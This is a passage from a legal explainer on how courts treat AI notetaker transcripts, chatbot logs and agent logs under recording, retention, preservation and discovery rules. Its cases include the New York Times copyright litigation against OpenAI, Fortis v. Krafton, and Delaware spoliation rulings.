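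In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a voice agent answered the plaintiff's call to a Chipotle restaurant. She heard that the call would be recorded, but alleges that nobody told her an outside AI company would receive it and use it to improve its models. She relies partly on SoundHound's privacy policy to argue that the company used the call for its own purposes and was not merely acting as the restaurant's tool. In the third case, *Thele v. Google*, a court in July 2026 dismissed a complaint about Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed, or any concrete harm. They have since filed an amended complaint.

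Medical scribes have led to similar suits. Alston & Bird, a law firm, discusses an April 2026 case against the California providers Sutter Health and MemorialCare, and notes that compliance with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, is not a complete defence to claims under state recording statutes. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a class action under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. So far these cases consist mostly of allegations, so they are better evidence of the legal risk of recording without clear notice than of what the courts will finally require.

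Illinois also limits how long companies can keep voiceprints, the measurements that let software recognise a person by voice. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint, and to destroy it when the original purpose ends or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in December 2025, a woman who attended an online meeting alleges that the Fireflies notetaker collected her voiceprint without written consent. The act does not cover ordinary transcripts, but it could affect notetakers that try to recognise the same speaker across meetings.

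### How vendor settings override a schedule

A company can fail to follow its own retention schedule, however careful, because a vendor's software does the deleting. Microsoft Teams, for example, deletes new meeting recordings after 120 days by default, though an administrator can change this. That period suits a recording used only to help with the minutes, but it is far too short for a California employer that scores interviews, or for a broker-dealer whose staff rely on a recorded call as their only note of a customer's instructions. Thomas and Pregasen favour short default periods with automatic deletion, and exceptions where the organisation has a business or legal reason to keep something longer. Someone then has to identify those exceptions before the records are deleted.

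Under a zero data retention term, an AI provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and outputs. This leaves fewer copies for a thief or an opposing party in a lawsuit to find. But a broker-dealer that treats prompts as records must save them in its own systems when they are created, because it cannot get them from the provider later. The term also binds only the company that agreed to it. A notetaker vendor can have a zero-retention contract with its language model provider and still store every customer's transcripts on its own servers for years.

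Vendors can also keep material for longer than the customer wants. Thomas and Pregasen explain that many contracts let the customer own the transcript but allow the vendor to keep "de-identified" or "aggregated" data drawn from it. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia warns that AI scribe companies may use personal information for their own purposes, including product development and model training.

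A lawsuit against the San Diego provider Sharp HealthCare illustrates how little control a customer may have over recordings its vendor holds. According to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review, a patient learned from his medical notes that an AI scribe had recorded his visit. The notes said he had consented, which he denies. *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent* reports that, according to the complaint, Sharp told him that it could not promptly delete his recording and that its vendor kept recordings for 30 days.

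Better contracts can close some of these gaps. The law firm Fisher Phillips recommends terms that give the customer control over retention and deletion, require a permanent log of access and deletion, and require the vendor to certify that it has destroyed the data. But a vendor contract doesn't cover copies that other people hold. Patients have begun to record and transcribe their medical visits with consumer apps, according to STAT News' *After hospitals, patients get a turn* (2026), and a clinic's deletion schedule doesn't delete the copies on a patient's phone. Similarly, the elevator company's schedule would not remove the transcript from the sensor supplier's inbox.

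## What must be preserved once a lawsuit is expected, and what follows if it is deleted?

A deletion timer that has been lawful for years can begin destroying evidence as soon as the organisation has reason to expect a lawsuit.

### When the duty begins

Rule 37(e) governs the federal penalties for losing electronic records, but, as Grimm (2015) points out in a note for the Federal Judicial Center, it does not create the duty to preserve them. That duty comes from judge-made law and applies once a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable. An organisation that should have foreseen the suit has the duty even if it did not foresee it. The paper *Rule 37(e)* describes a Nevada case, decided shortly before the current rule took effect, about a customer's fall in a grocery store. Ten days after the accident, the store knew that the customer had hired a lawyer, and the court gave the jury an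 adverse inference instruction over the lost video. The elevator company's duty probably starts on the day the passenger is injured, and a letter from the passenger's lawyer would certainly trigger it.

Favro's *Recent Cases Spotlight Retention Lessons for AI Content from Video Recordings* describes two federal orders from August 2025 that depended on when a lawsuit was expected. In one, *Johnson v. Tuskegee University*, the plaintiff wanted the recording of a 2022 Zoom meeting that he had attended with the university's general counsel and others. The university's system deleted recordings after 30 days and kept them recoverable for another 30. Staff searched employees' email and computers for a copy and found none. Because the recording had disappeared months before the university learned of the lawsuit, the court refused to impose sanctions.

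In *Malhotra v. CVS Health Corporation*, a woman suing over alleged discrimination at work asked for Teams videos and messages. CVS kept no video unless a user chose to record the call, and it deleted messages after 90 days. She lost because, even on the assumptions most favourable to her, the material was gone at least two months before the duty to preserve it arose.

Neither order dealt with AI transcripts or summaries. Favro, a lawyer who specialises in electronic evidence, thinks the same reasoning covers them and recommends deleting them on a schedule. A summary loses most of its value once colleagues have dealt with its tasks, but any mistakes remain in it, and the company may later have to pay lawyers to read it. Favro is probably right about the timing, since the test for when the duty to keep records begins doesn't depend on what software produced them. The orders give weaker support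 to any particular deletion period. Both organisations had deleted the material before they had a duty to keep it, and a company that shortened its schedule because it saw a dispute coming would be in a much worse position.

Defendants sometimes argue that the duty to preserve evidence starts only when their lawyers send a formal hold notice. Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of the largest American corporate disputes, rejected a version of that argument in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation* (2026). WWE shareholders allege that the company's controlling shareholder, Vincent McMahon, steered a 2023 merger towards a friend who offered him help with a federal investigation into alleged sexual misconduct. WWE sent a hold notice about the misconduct allegations in June 2022 and another about the sale in January 2023. McMahon and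 other executives argued that they had no duty to keep messages about the sale until the second notice.

Laster disagreed for two reasons. First, the lost messages could easily have dealt with both the misconduct and the sale, which would bring them under the first notice. Second, the duty to keep evidence about the sale had arisen by 31 August 2022, more than four months before the second notice, because shareholders sue over mergers so often that experienced parties expect it. A hold notice is strong evidence that an organisation expected a lawsuit, but not having issued one is no defence.

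### What a litigation hold must reach

Under the Delaware cases that Laster applies, an organisation that has sent the notice must also make sure that the recipients understand and obey it, and must suspend its own routine deletion. Individuals have to turn off automatic deletion on their phones, and find out how if they don't know. The WWE notices also covered records that people had not yet created. A company that uses AI tools therefore has to check several systems.

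- **Notetaker accounts.** Someone has to stop the deletion timer and save the recording along with the transcript and summary.
- **Chat histories.** Many chatbot set-ups delete conversations automatically, and some offer temporary sessions that leave no history, as Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* warns. An engineer who discusses the accident in a temporary chat after the hold creates evidence and then loses it.
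- **Agent logs.** Logging systems often overwrite their oldest entries, and the elevator company's agent may go on editing the maintenance schedule after the accident. The company should export the log and save the schedule as it stood that day.
- **Vendor copies.** A contractual right to obtain or keep the vendor's copy also makes the company responsible for its loss.

Courts have sanctioned parties for data that their vendors deleted. *Rule 37(e)* mentions a party that was sanctioned after it stopped paying the business that stored its data and the business deleted it. More recently, according to Law360's *Allianz Affiliate Hit With Sanctions Over Data Spoliation*, a federal court in New York sanctioned an insurer after a software vendor accidentally deleted relevant data. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* reports commentary that the duty to preserve may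 extend to AI that a company runs through a cloud service such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. The elevator company should write to its notetaker's vendor as soon as it sends its own staff a hold notice. If a contract term provides for zero data retention, the company must save new prompts and outputs itself.

Shared tools make preservation harder. On the messaging app Signal, any participant in a chat can set a timer that deletes the messages from everyone's phone. Similarly, when an outside host controls the notetaker, a hold that reaches only one participant may fail because the host can still delete the record.

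A party still need not keep every document, and the committee note to the 2015 amendment of Rule 37(e) says that perfect preservation is often impossible. Judges consider the cost of preservation, the party's resources and its experience of litigation. They will be less lenient with a company that has a legal department than with an individual who has never been sued.

### Rule 37(e) as a series of questions

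Suppose the elevator company's notetaker deletes transcripts after 180 days. The passenger is injured in the fourth month, nobody turns off automatic deletion, and the transcript is deleted about two months later. A federal judge would work through five questions.

1. *Should the company have preserved the transcript?* Yes, because the accident made a lawsuit foreseeable and the transcript concerns the faulty sensor. If the timer had run out before the accident and no earlier dispute had triggered the duty, the inquiry would end here.
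2. *Did it lose the transcript because it failed to take reasonable steps?* The judge looks at what the company did, and its good faith doesn't matter yet. Leaving a known timer on would normally count as a failure. A flood at the vendor's data centre might not, although the judge could ask whether the company knew of the risk and protected against it.
3. *Can anyone restore or replace it?* Besides the supplier's emailed copy, the vendor may have a backup. The effort should be in proportion to the importance of the record. If a copy turns up, Rule 37(e) provides no remedy, even against a company that tried to destroy the evidence, though the judge may be able to punish the attempt under other powers.
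4. *Did the loss prejudice the passenger?* The federal rule doesn't put the burden of proof on either side. Measures to cure it can include letting the jury hear about the deletion or stopping the company from making a particular argument.
5. *Did the company intend to deprive the passenger of the transcript?* Only then may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, give the jury an adverse inference instruction, dismiss a claim or enter judgment by default. No separate finding of prejudice is necessary.

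The third question could be hard to answer for AI records. If the recording survives, the company can run it through a speech recogniser again, and the new text would probably replace the lost transcript. A transcript is a poor replacement for a lost recording when the dispute is over whether the engineer said "didn't", and an AI summary is worse.

Rule 37(e) covers only electronic records. If a manager shreds a printed transcript and no copy remains, older case law applies, and some federal courts have allowed an adverse inference for negligent loss.

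The Court of Chancery has its own Rule 37(e), which largely follows the federal rule but allows the most severe sanctions at a lower level of fault.

| What the judge finds | Federal courts | Delaware Court of Chancery |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable loss and prejudice, with no worse fault than negligence | Measures needed to cure the prejudice | The same |
| Recklessness | Still only measures that cure the prejudice | Presumption that the lost material was unfavourable, dismissal or default judgment |
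| Intent to deprive the other side | The severest sanctions, even without proof of prejudice | The severest sanctions, with prejudice still required on Laster's reading |

Delaware judges also make prejudice easier to establish. The party seeking sanctions need only give a plausible explanation of why the lost material could have mattered, and the party that lost it must then show that the loss did no harm. Otherwise, the party seeking sanctions would have to prove the contents of messages it never saw.

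In the WWE case, the executives had set Signal chats to delete messages after periods ranging from an hour to a day, and had changed these settings by hand after receiving hold notices. Laster found them at least reckless and did not need to decide before trial whether they had acted intentionally. The court will presume a limited number of facts against McMahon and Nick Khan, the company president who had encouraged others to use Signal. The defendants can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". In federal court, recklessness alone would not have allowed the judge to presume that the messages were unfavourable.

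### Negligent, reckless and intentional deletion in one case

Vice Chancellor Will's letter opinion in *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Ryan Lane, et al* (2026), dated 2 September, finds three degrees of fault in Gabriel Gliksberg's use of the same kind of setting. Gliksberg is the sole principal of ATG, an investment fund that wanted to replace directors of a public company called Empery Digital. The board rejected ATG's nominations, and ATG sued. In a trial opinion on 28 August, which also dealt with AI transcripts, Will ruled that ATG's notice complied with the bylaws at issue and that the board had breached its duties by rejecting it. The letter opinion addresses the defendants' remaining complaint, that Gliksberg had lost messages on Signal and WhatsApp.

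The parties first disagreed about when the duty began. The defendants said it began in January, when Gliksberg hired lawyers and started recruiting nominees. ATG said late March, when the board rejected the nominations, and argued that planning a campaign for board seats is different from expecting a lawsuit. Will accepted that distinction but chose 12 February, when Empery's lawyers rejected ATG's demand for changes to the board. By then ATG knew that friendly discussions were over and was working with litigation lawyers. It had also advertised the strategic use of litigation to its own investors, and some of Gliksberg's earlier campaigns had ended in court.

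Will then judged what Gliksberg did after that date:

- Leaving auto-delete on was at least negligent.
- Failing to turn it off after ATG's lawyers sent a formal hold was at least reckless. Gliksberg left it on for more than two weeks after the notice, until 14 April.
- Turning it on in a WhatsApp chat with a board nominee on 16 February, four days after the duty arose, was evidence of intentional disregard for the duty.

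The defendants asked Will to presume from the lost messages that Gliksberg had an undisclosed, coordinated plan for Empery. Will called the request moot. No bylaw required ATG to disclose such a plan, so presuming one existed could not change who won. Raising ATG's burden of proof would not have changed the outcome either, because the dispute depended on the text of the bylaws.

To award legal costs, Will needed to find only that ATG had a duty to preserve the messages and breached it. ATG argued that the defendants had obtained enough substitute evidence to remove any prejudice. Will answered that they had spent heavily to get that evidence, and that it did not fully replace messages written at the time. ATG kept the relief it had won at trial, but it must pay the defendants' reasonable legal costs for the sanctions motion and the extra discovery.

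A federal judge could also have required payment to cure the prejudice, but recklessness after the hold notice would not have been enough for an adverse inference. The change of setting on 16 February would have been the best evidence for one, but the judge would still have had to find that Gliksberg made the change to keep the messages from an opponent, not just in disregard of a duty.

The WWE and ATG decisions both concern people who chose to delete, but many cases will involve someone who left automatic deletion on. In *Goldstein v. Denner*, a hedge fund's head trader received a litigation hold but did not change the iPhone setting that deleted texts after 30 days. The Delaware Court of Chancery ordered the defendants to pay the plaintiffs' costs of the spoliation motion. An employee who leaves automatic deletion on in a notetaker account after receiving a hold would have much the same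 problem.

In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, decided in May 2026, a federal court in Alabama suspended a lawyer who had deleted ChatGPT account logs to cover up fake legal citations, according to Exterro's *Digital Cover-Up Triggers Career-Altering Sanctions for Deleting ChatGPT Account Logs*. The court was punishing the lawyer's dishonesty towards it, so the case is a poor guide to how courts would treat a company that lost a chat history by accident. In a Delaware dispute over an acquisition, the chief executive of the game company Krafton admitted at trial to deleting AI chat logs, according to Cooley's *Yes, Your CEO's AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)*.

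None of these decisions concerns an agent log. The same five questions should apply, but reasonable steps to preserve records will be harder to define for a system that writes thousands of entries an hour.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

The largest dispute over preserving AI records concerns the conversations of people outside the lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in federal court in New York. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users, and they wanted its output logs as evidence. OpenAI normally kept users' conversations but removed deleted and temporary chats within 30 days.

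In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. The publishers renewed their request. Wang granted it on 13 May, the day after they filed a letter arguing that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". It applied even where a user or a privacy law required deletion. One of Wang's reasons was that OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve the data without an order.

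The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall would be more likely to delete those conversations, so the surviving logs would make copying look rarer than it was. In an objection filed on 3 June, OpenAI (2025) answered that the publishers had no evidence of this and that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, more than enough for a representative sample. It said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved had nothing to do with their claims. It also said that it had told the Times about its deletion practices in February 2024 and heard no objection for ten months, and that hundreds of millions of users were losing control over conversations about their families, finances and businesses.

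The size of the surviving archive does not answer the publishers' point, because even a huge sample is biased if people selectively delete the relevant conversations. Wang asked for proposals to test whether they do by comparing conversations marked for deletion with the rest. OpenAI's objection was stronger for its API, the service that lets other companies build its models into their own software. The standard 30-day deletion period applied to all stored API data, so customers could not selectively delete conversations to hide infringement. Wang kept the order in force for API data anyway. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be infringing copyright.

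OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted data ended by agreement as of 26 September, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), entered on 9 October. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, many of them news sites, wherever the users were. The agreement did not change either side's obligations under Rule 37(e).

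Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026) cites the May order as confirmation that at least one court treats AI-generated content as evidence that a party must preserve. An ordinary company is unlikely to face an order this broad, because the publishers' claims were about ChatGPT's outputs. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan give more widely useful advice in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, recommending that companies build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. OpenAI had told the court that full compliance would require significant changes to its data infrastructure.

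The parties still dispute what OpenAI lost. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs and postponed a decision on sanctions. The News Plaintiffs (2026) filed a new sanctions motion in July, alleging that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them, and that it kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and to tell the jury that the logs contain, or would have shown, systematic copying.

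OpenAI has denied deleting data in response to the litigation. In August it told the court that the publishers' sanctions motion mischaracterises events and treats routine discovery practices as misconduct, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). The publishers rely partly on Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying a court's discovery orders and does not have Rule 37(e)'s requirement of intent to deprive. If they can prove that OpenAI deleted logs after 13 May 2025, those deletions will be easier to punish than earlier ones.

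## When must AI records be handed over to the other side?

In federal court, a party has to hand over an AI record, such as a transcript or chat log, only if it is relevant, proportionate to the needs of the case, not privileged, and in that party's possession, custody or control.

### Applying the three tests

Relevance is usually the easiest test to meet, because the record only has to bear on a fact that matters to the case. Proportionality depends on six considerations listed in Rule 26: the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, the parties' resources, how much the material would help to resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Courts disagree about when a party controls a record. Some require a legal right to obtain it, while others, including federal courts in New York, accept a practical ability to get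 it.

The elevator company's meeting transcript meets all three tests. It concerns the faulty sensor, it is a single file that costs almost nothing to download, and the company's contract with the vendor that holds the file lets the company fetch it. A request for every transcript from the past five years that mentions doors would be harder to justify, because the company's employees talk about doors constantly. A judge would probably limit the request to the sensor model, a few employees and a period of months.

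Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) advises companies to specify in the vendor contract which records the vendor keeps, how long it keeps them, and how it will help produce them in a lawsuit. Without such terms, the customer may have little leverage over the vendor when an opponent asks for the vendor's logs.

**A chat history in an employee's personal account.** Suppose one of the engineers went home after the meeting and asked ChatGPT, on a personal account, whether a sensor with these symptoms could miss a person. That exchange would be highly relevant and short, but the company may not control it. In the *Pork Antitrust Litigation*, a federal court in Minnesota held in 2022 that the food company Hormel did not control text messages on its employees' own phones, even though they used the phones for work. A court could treat a personal chatbot account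 the same way.

The passenger can instead subpoena the engineer, who can log in and export the conversation. A subpoena to OpenAI is less likely to work, because the federal Stored Communications Act stops many online services from giving the contents of users' messages to private litigants. Courts have not settled how far that law covers chatbots. In England, the Court of Appeal upheld an order in *Phones 4U v EE* (2021) that companies ask certain staff to let independent IT consultants search their personal phones for work messages.

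The company controls its own agent's log, so the main issue is the log's size. Suppose the agent has written four million entries since the company installed it. The passenger clearly needs the few dozen from the evening when the agent changed the inspection interval. Most of the others concern different buildings and have no obvious bearing on the accident. But if the company argues in its defense that the agent reliably carried out the new schedule, the entries for other buildings become relevant, because they show whether it did.

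Rule 26 lets a party initially withhold electronic information that would be unduly burdensome or costly to retrieve, such as entries in a compressed archive. If the passenger challenges this, the company must prove the burden, and the judge can still order production for good cause. Rule 34 requires the company to produce the log in the form in which it ordinarily keeps it or in another reasonably usable form, unless the parties agree or the judge orders otherwise. Sixty thousand printed pages would probably not qualify, because nobody could sort or search them electronically.

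### A chief executive's chats in *Fortis v. Krafton*

A chat log can be unusually good evidence of why a company acted. Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.*, quoted at length from ChatGPT's advice to a chief executive who wanted to avoid a large payment.

Krafton, a South Korean game company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021. It paid $500 million immediately and promised a further payment, known as an earnout, of $3.12 for each dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to a maximum of $250 million. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in operational control for as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for narrowly defined reasons.

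By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release an early version of the game *Subnautica 2* in August. Krafton's finance staff predicted that the release would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Krafton valued the studio at only about $93.5 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the contract was a bad deal and feared looking like a "pushover".

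On 2 June a colleague warned Kim that dismissing the three for cause would probably not remove the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim turned to ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. At its suggestion, he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal over the earnout or take over the studio. ChatGPT then drafted a strategy in case no deal was possible. Among other things, it recommended:

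- telling fans repeatedly that quality came first
- locking down the rights to publish the game and access to its code
- preparing materials for a legal defence

Will found that Krafton followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations over the next month. It posted a message to fans on the studio's website and locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the main online store for its games. On 1 July it dismissed Gill and the founders. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. In court, Krafton dropped that reason and argued instead that the founders had secretly given up most of their work, and that Gill and both founders had downloaded large amounts of company data.

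Will called these new reasons pretextual. The ChatGPT exchanges support that conclusion because they show Krafton planning a takeover soon after it learned how large the earnout might be, but they did not decide the case alone. Other messages showed that Krafton had long known about the founders' reduced roles and had supported them. Will thought the downloads were wrong, but accepted that the three were trying to protect the studio's work and were not deceiving Krafton. Motive could matter more in the second phase, which will consider whether Krafton broke a promise not to act primarily to deprive the sellers of the earnout.

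The ChatGPT logs that Kim admitted deleting included the conversation about cancelling the earnout, according to a footnote in the opinion. The court knew what ChatGPT had answered because Kim had complained about it to a colleague on Slack. He had also shared the no-deal strategy with Krafton's head of strategy. Will's remedy did not penalize the deletions, but Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, think the deletions may feature prominently in the second phase.

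Will restored Gill as chief executive, with authority over the game's early release, and ordered Krafton to give him back his access to Steam. Krafton may not use the studio's board to get around the order. Will did not reinstate the founders, because Gill's return was enough to restore the control the contract promised. She also extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, the time Gill had been out, to 15 September 2026. The sellers can extend it again to March 2027. In the second phase, the court will decide whether Krafton also owes damages.

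### Officials' prompts in a dispute over grants

Prompts can also show how a government made a decision. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants, and scholarly associations and writers sued in federal court in New York. Evidence made public in 2026 showed that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had put short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT. They asked whether each grant related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion, without defining the term, and requested answers of fewer than 120 characters. The plaintiffs used the exchanges to argue that the government had chosen which grants to cancel based on viewpoint, with little individual review.

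Officials' AI prompts often stay hidden in suits against agencies, because a court normally reviews an agency's decision using the file the agency compiled. If officials leave their prompts out, challengers may never learn about them unless the judge allows wider discovery.

### Who can obtain a dead user's conversations?

In several injury suits against OpenAI, the chat log is the main account of what happened before a death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and quoted them in their complaint. OpenAI replied that the quotations were selective and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. The company said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Neither side's selection can show what ChatGPT's answers were like overall, so the court needs the full log.

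Relatives without the user's phone or password have a harder time getting chat records. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had posted videos of some of his conversations with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot appeared to support his delusions. Adams's estate sued OpenAI that December and complained that the company would not provide the complete chat history.

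Before a lawsuit, a dead user's executor probably has the best claim to the records. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the Stored Communications Act did not stop Yahoo from giving a dead man's emails to the representatives of his estate, because they could consent for him. Most states also have a statute on digital property, but it generally gives an executor the contents of private messages only if the user consented while alive. It is uncertain how either rule applies to a conversation with a chatbot.

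A victim's family cannot consent on behalf of the person who killed their relative. Their better route is discovery in their own lawsuit, where OpenAI is a party, holds the log and would struggle to call it irrelevant. But they have to write the complaint before they get the log, and it must be detailed enough to survive a motion to dismiss. The Raines could quote from hundreds of messages, while Adams's estate had to rely on what Soelberg had chosen to post.

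### The order to produce 20 million conversations

In the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI, most of the conversations at issue belong to people with no connection to the lawsuit. The newspapers first asked for logs related to their content in May 2024. OpenAI (2025) said in a December brief that it compresses old conversations, leaving only a few details, such as the date, searchable. It would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every mention of The New York Times, so the two sides agreed to use a sample.

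The publishers and OpenAI then argued about the size of the sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million while reserving the right to seek more. They chose the conversations from a list of metadata that OpenAI supplied. PPC Land describes the sample as a random selection of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, containing up to 80 million pairs of prompts and answers. It left out business, education and API customers.

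The sample had to be large because relevant conversations were rare. The publishers and their expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations had a specific connection to their works. At that rate, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 to 1,200 such conversations, while a sample of 20,000 would probably contain one or none.

#### Why OpenAI could not do the searching itself

In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that matched. It would use keywords and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in the publishers' articles. For the rest, it offered data from classifiers, which sort conversations by type, but not the text itself.

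The publishers wanted the whole sample because, they argued, their experts could not study how people use ChatGPT from searches that OpenAI ran for them. They also wanted it to answer OpenAI's accusation that they had "hacked" the chatbot to manufacture examples of copying.

In November, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and in December refused to reconsider. The main reason was relevance. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and conversations with no copied text may help show whether that defence is sound. A search for copied text would leave those conversations out.

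District Judge Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* quotes Stein's view that Wang's reasons for ordering the full sample were enough, even though Wang had not explicitly explained why OpenAI's search proposal was unacceptable. Stein also found that OpenAI had cited no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method.

#### How the judges weighed privacy

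Wang accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but considered them sufficiently protected. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI kept, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the material.

OpenAI's best objection was to the second safeguard, because its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers but not other private content. A conversation about someone's immigration status or finances is still private without a name attached, and its details could sometimes reveal who wrote it. OpenAI also complained of unequal treatment, because Wang had refused to make the Times produce its own chat logs, which contained the same kind of private information.

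OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeals court decision about secretly recorded telephone calls. Stein thought the privacy interests in that case were much stronger. ChatGPT's users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. This distinguishes the two cases, but probably few users expected a newspaper's lawyers to read what they typed.

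Another court could reach a different outcome. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein asked only whether Wang's orders were clearly erroneous or contrary to law. Another magistrate judge could give privacy more weight, and a district judge might affirm that decision under the same standard. A company would also have a better argument for producing only the matching logs if its defence did not depend on how its whole user base behaves.

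#### The dispute in late 2026

The publishers sought more than the 20 million conversations, and in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million additional logs. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as "recently discovered". According to Bloomberg Law, they date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Copying may therefore be more common in them than in later conversations.

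OpenAI has also asked the Times for the prompts and outputs behind an exhibit of copied articles in the newspaper's complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Those prompts could show whether ordinary requests produced the copies or whether someone had to work hard to get them.

In July, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs and training data for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). If the publishers are right, they may have spent two years negotiating over samples when OpenAI could have searched much more of its archive.

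By 2 November the parties were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide issues without a trial. The publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works, and fair use is still undecided (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Narrowing a request without hiding evidence

Parties normally search their own files in litigation, and the OpenAI orders do not give every opponent a right to the raw data. But the party that runs the search also chooses the search terms, and its opponent can't see what the search missed. If the elevator company searched its records for "sensor", it would miss log entries that identify the device by part number and transcripts in which the software wrote "censor". Data Privacy and Security Insider warns that an opponent may call an offer to run the search "control-shifting".

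One solution is to agree on the search terms in advance and then check a random sample of the records that did not match. If the passenger's expert reads n of these and finds nothing relevant, the share of relevant records among them all is probably no more than about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 irrelevant entries, the upper limit is about 0.1%. A log of four million entries could still contain up to 4,000 relevant ones, so the check is useful but can't prove that the search found everything.

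**Sampling** works well for measuring how often something happens, such as how often the agent changes a schedule without approval. It is a poor way to find a particular event, which the passenger should request by date. It also matters what counts as one record in the sample. Wang had cited an order in the *Concord* case for Anthropic to produce five million records, but OpenAI pointed out that each of those was a single prompt and answer, while its own sample contained complete conversations. Complete conversations expose more about the user, but also give the context needed to understand an answer. One agent task may likewise produce hundreds of entries that make little sense alone, so the passenger should ask for a sample of complete tasks.

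**De-identification** suits records about people outside the dispute. The elevator company could replace its other customers' names with codes, giving each building one consistent code so that the passenger's expert can still follow its inspections. De-identification would work badly for the meeting transcript, because the passenger needs to know which employee admitted to seeing the fault.

A **protective order** can cover records when the names in them can't be removed. Under Rule 26, a judge who finds good cause can allow only outside lawyers and experts to see the records, require them to read the records on a secure computer, and forbid them to use the records outside the case. In the OpenAI case, the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants may read the conversations, but the newspaper's journalists may not. The protection weakens once a party attaches a conversation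 to an important motion or shows it to a jury. The public generally has a right to see the evidence a court relies on, so anyone who wants to keep the conversation sealed needs a strong reason.

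## When does legal privilege protect AI records?

Attorney-client privilege and work product protection both let a party withhold relevant records. A client can lose attorney-client privilege for a communication by showing it to almost any outsider, but work product normally stays protected unless it goes to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it to one. In 2026 several judges applied these rules to chatbots, whose providers store what users type.

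### The 31 documents in *Heppner*

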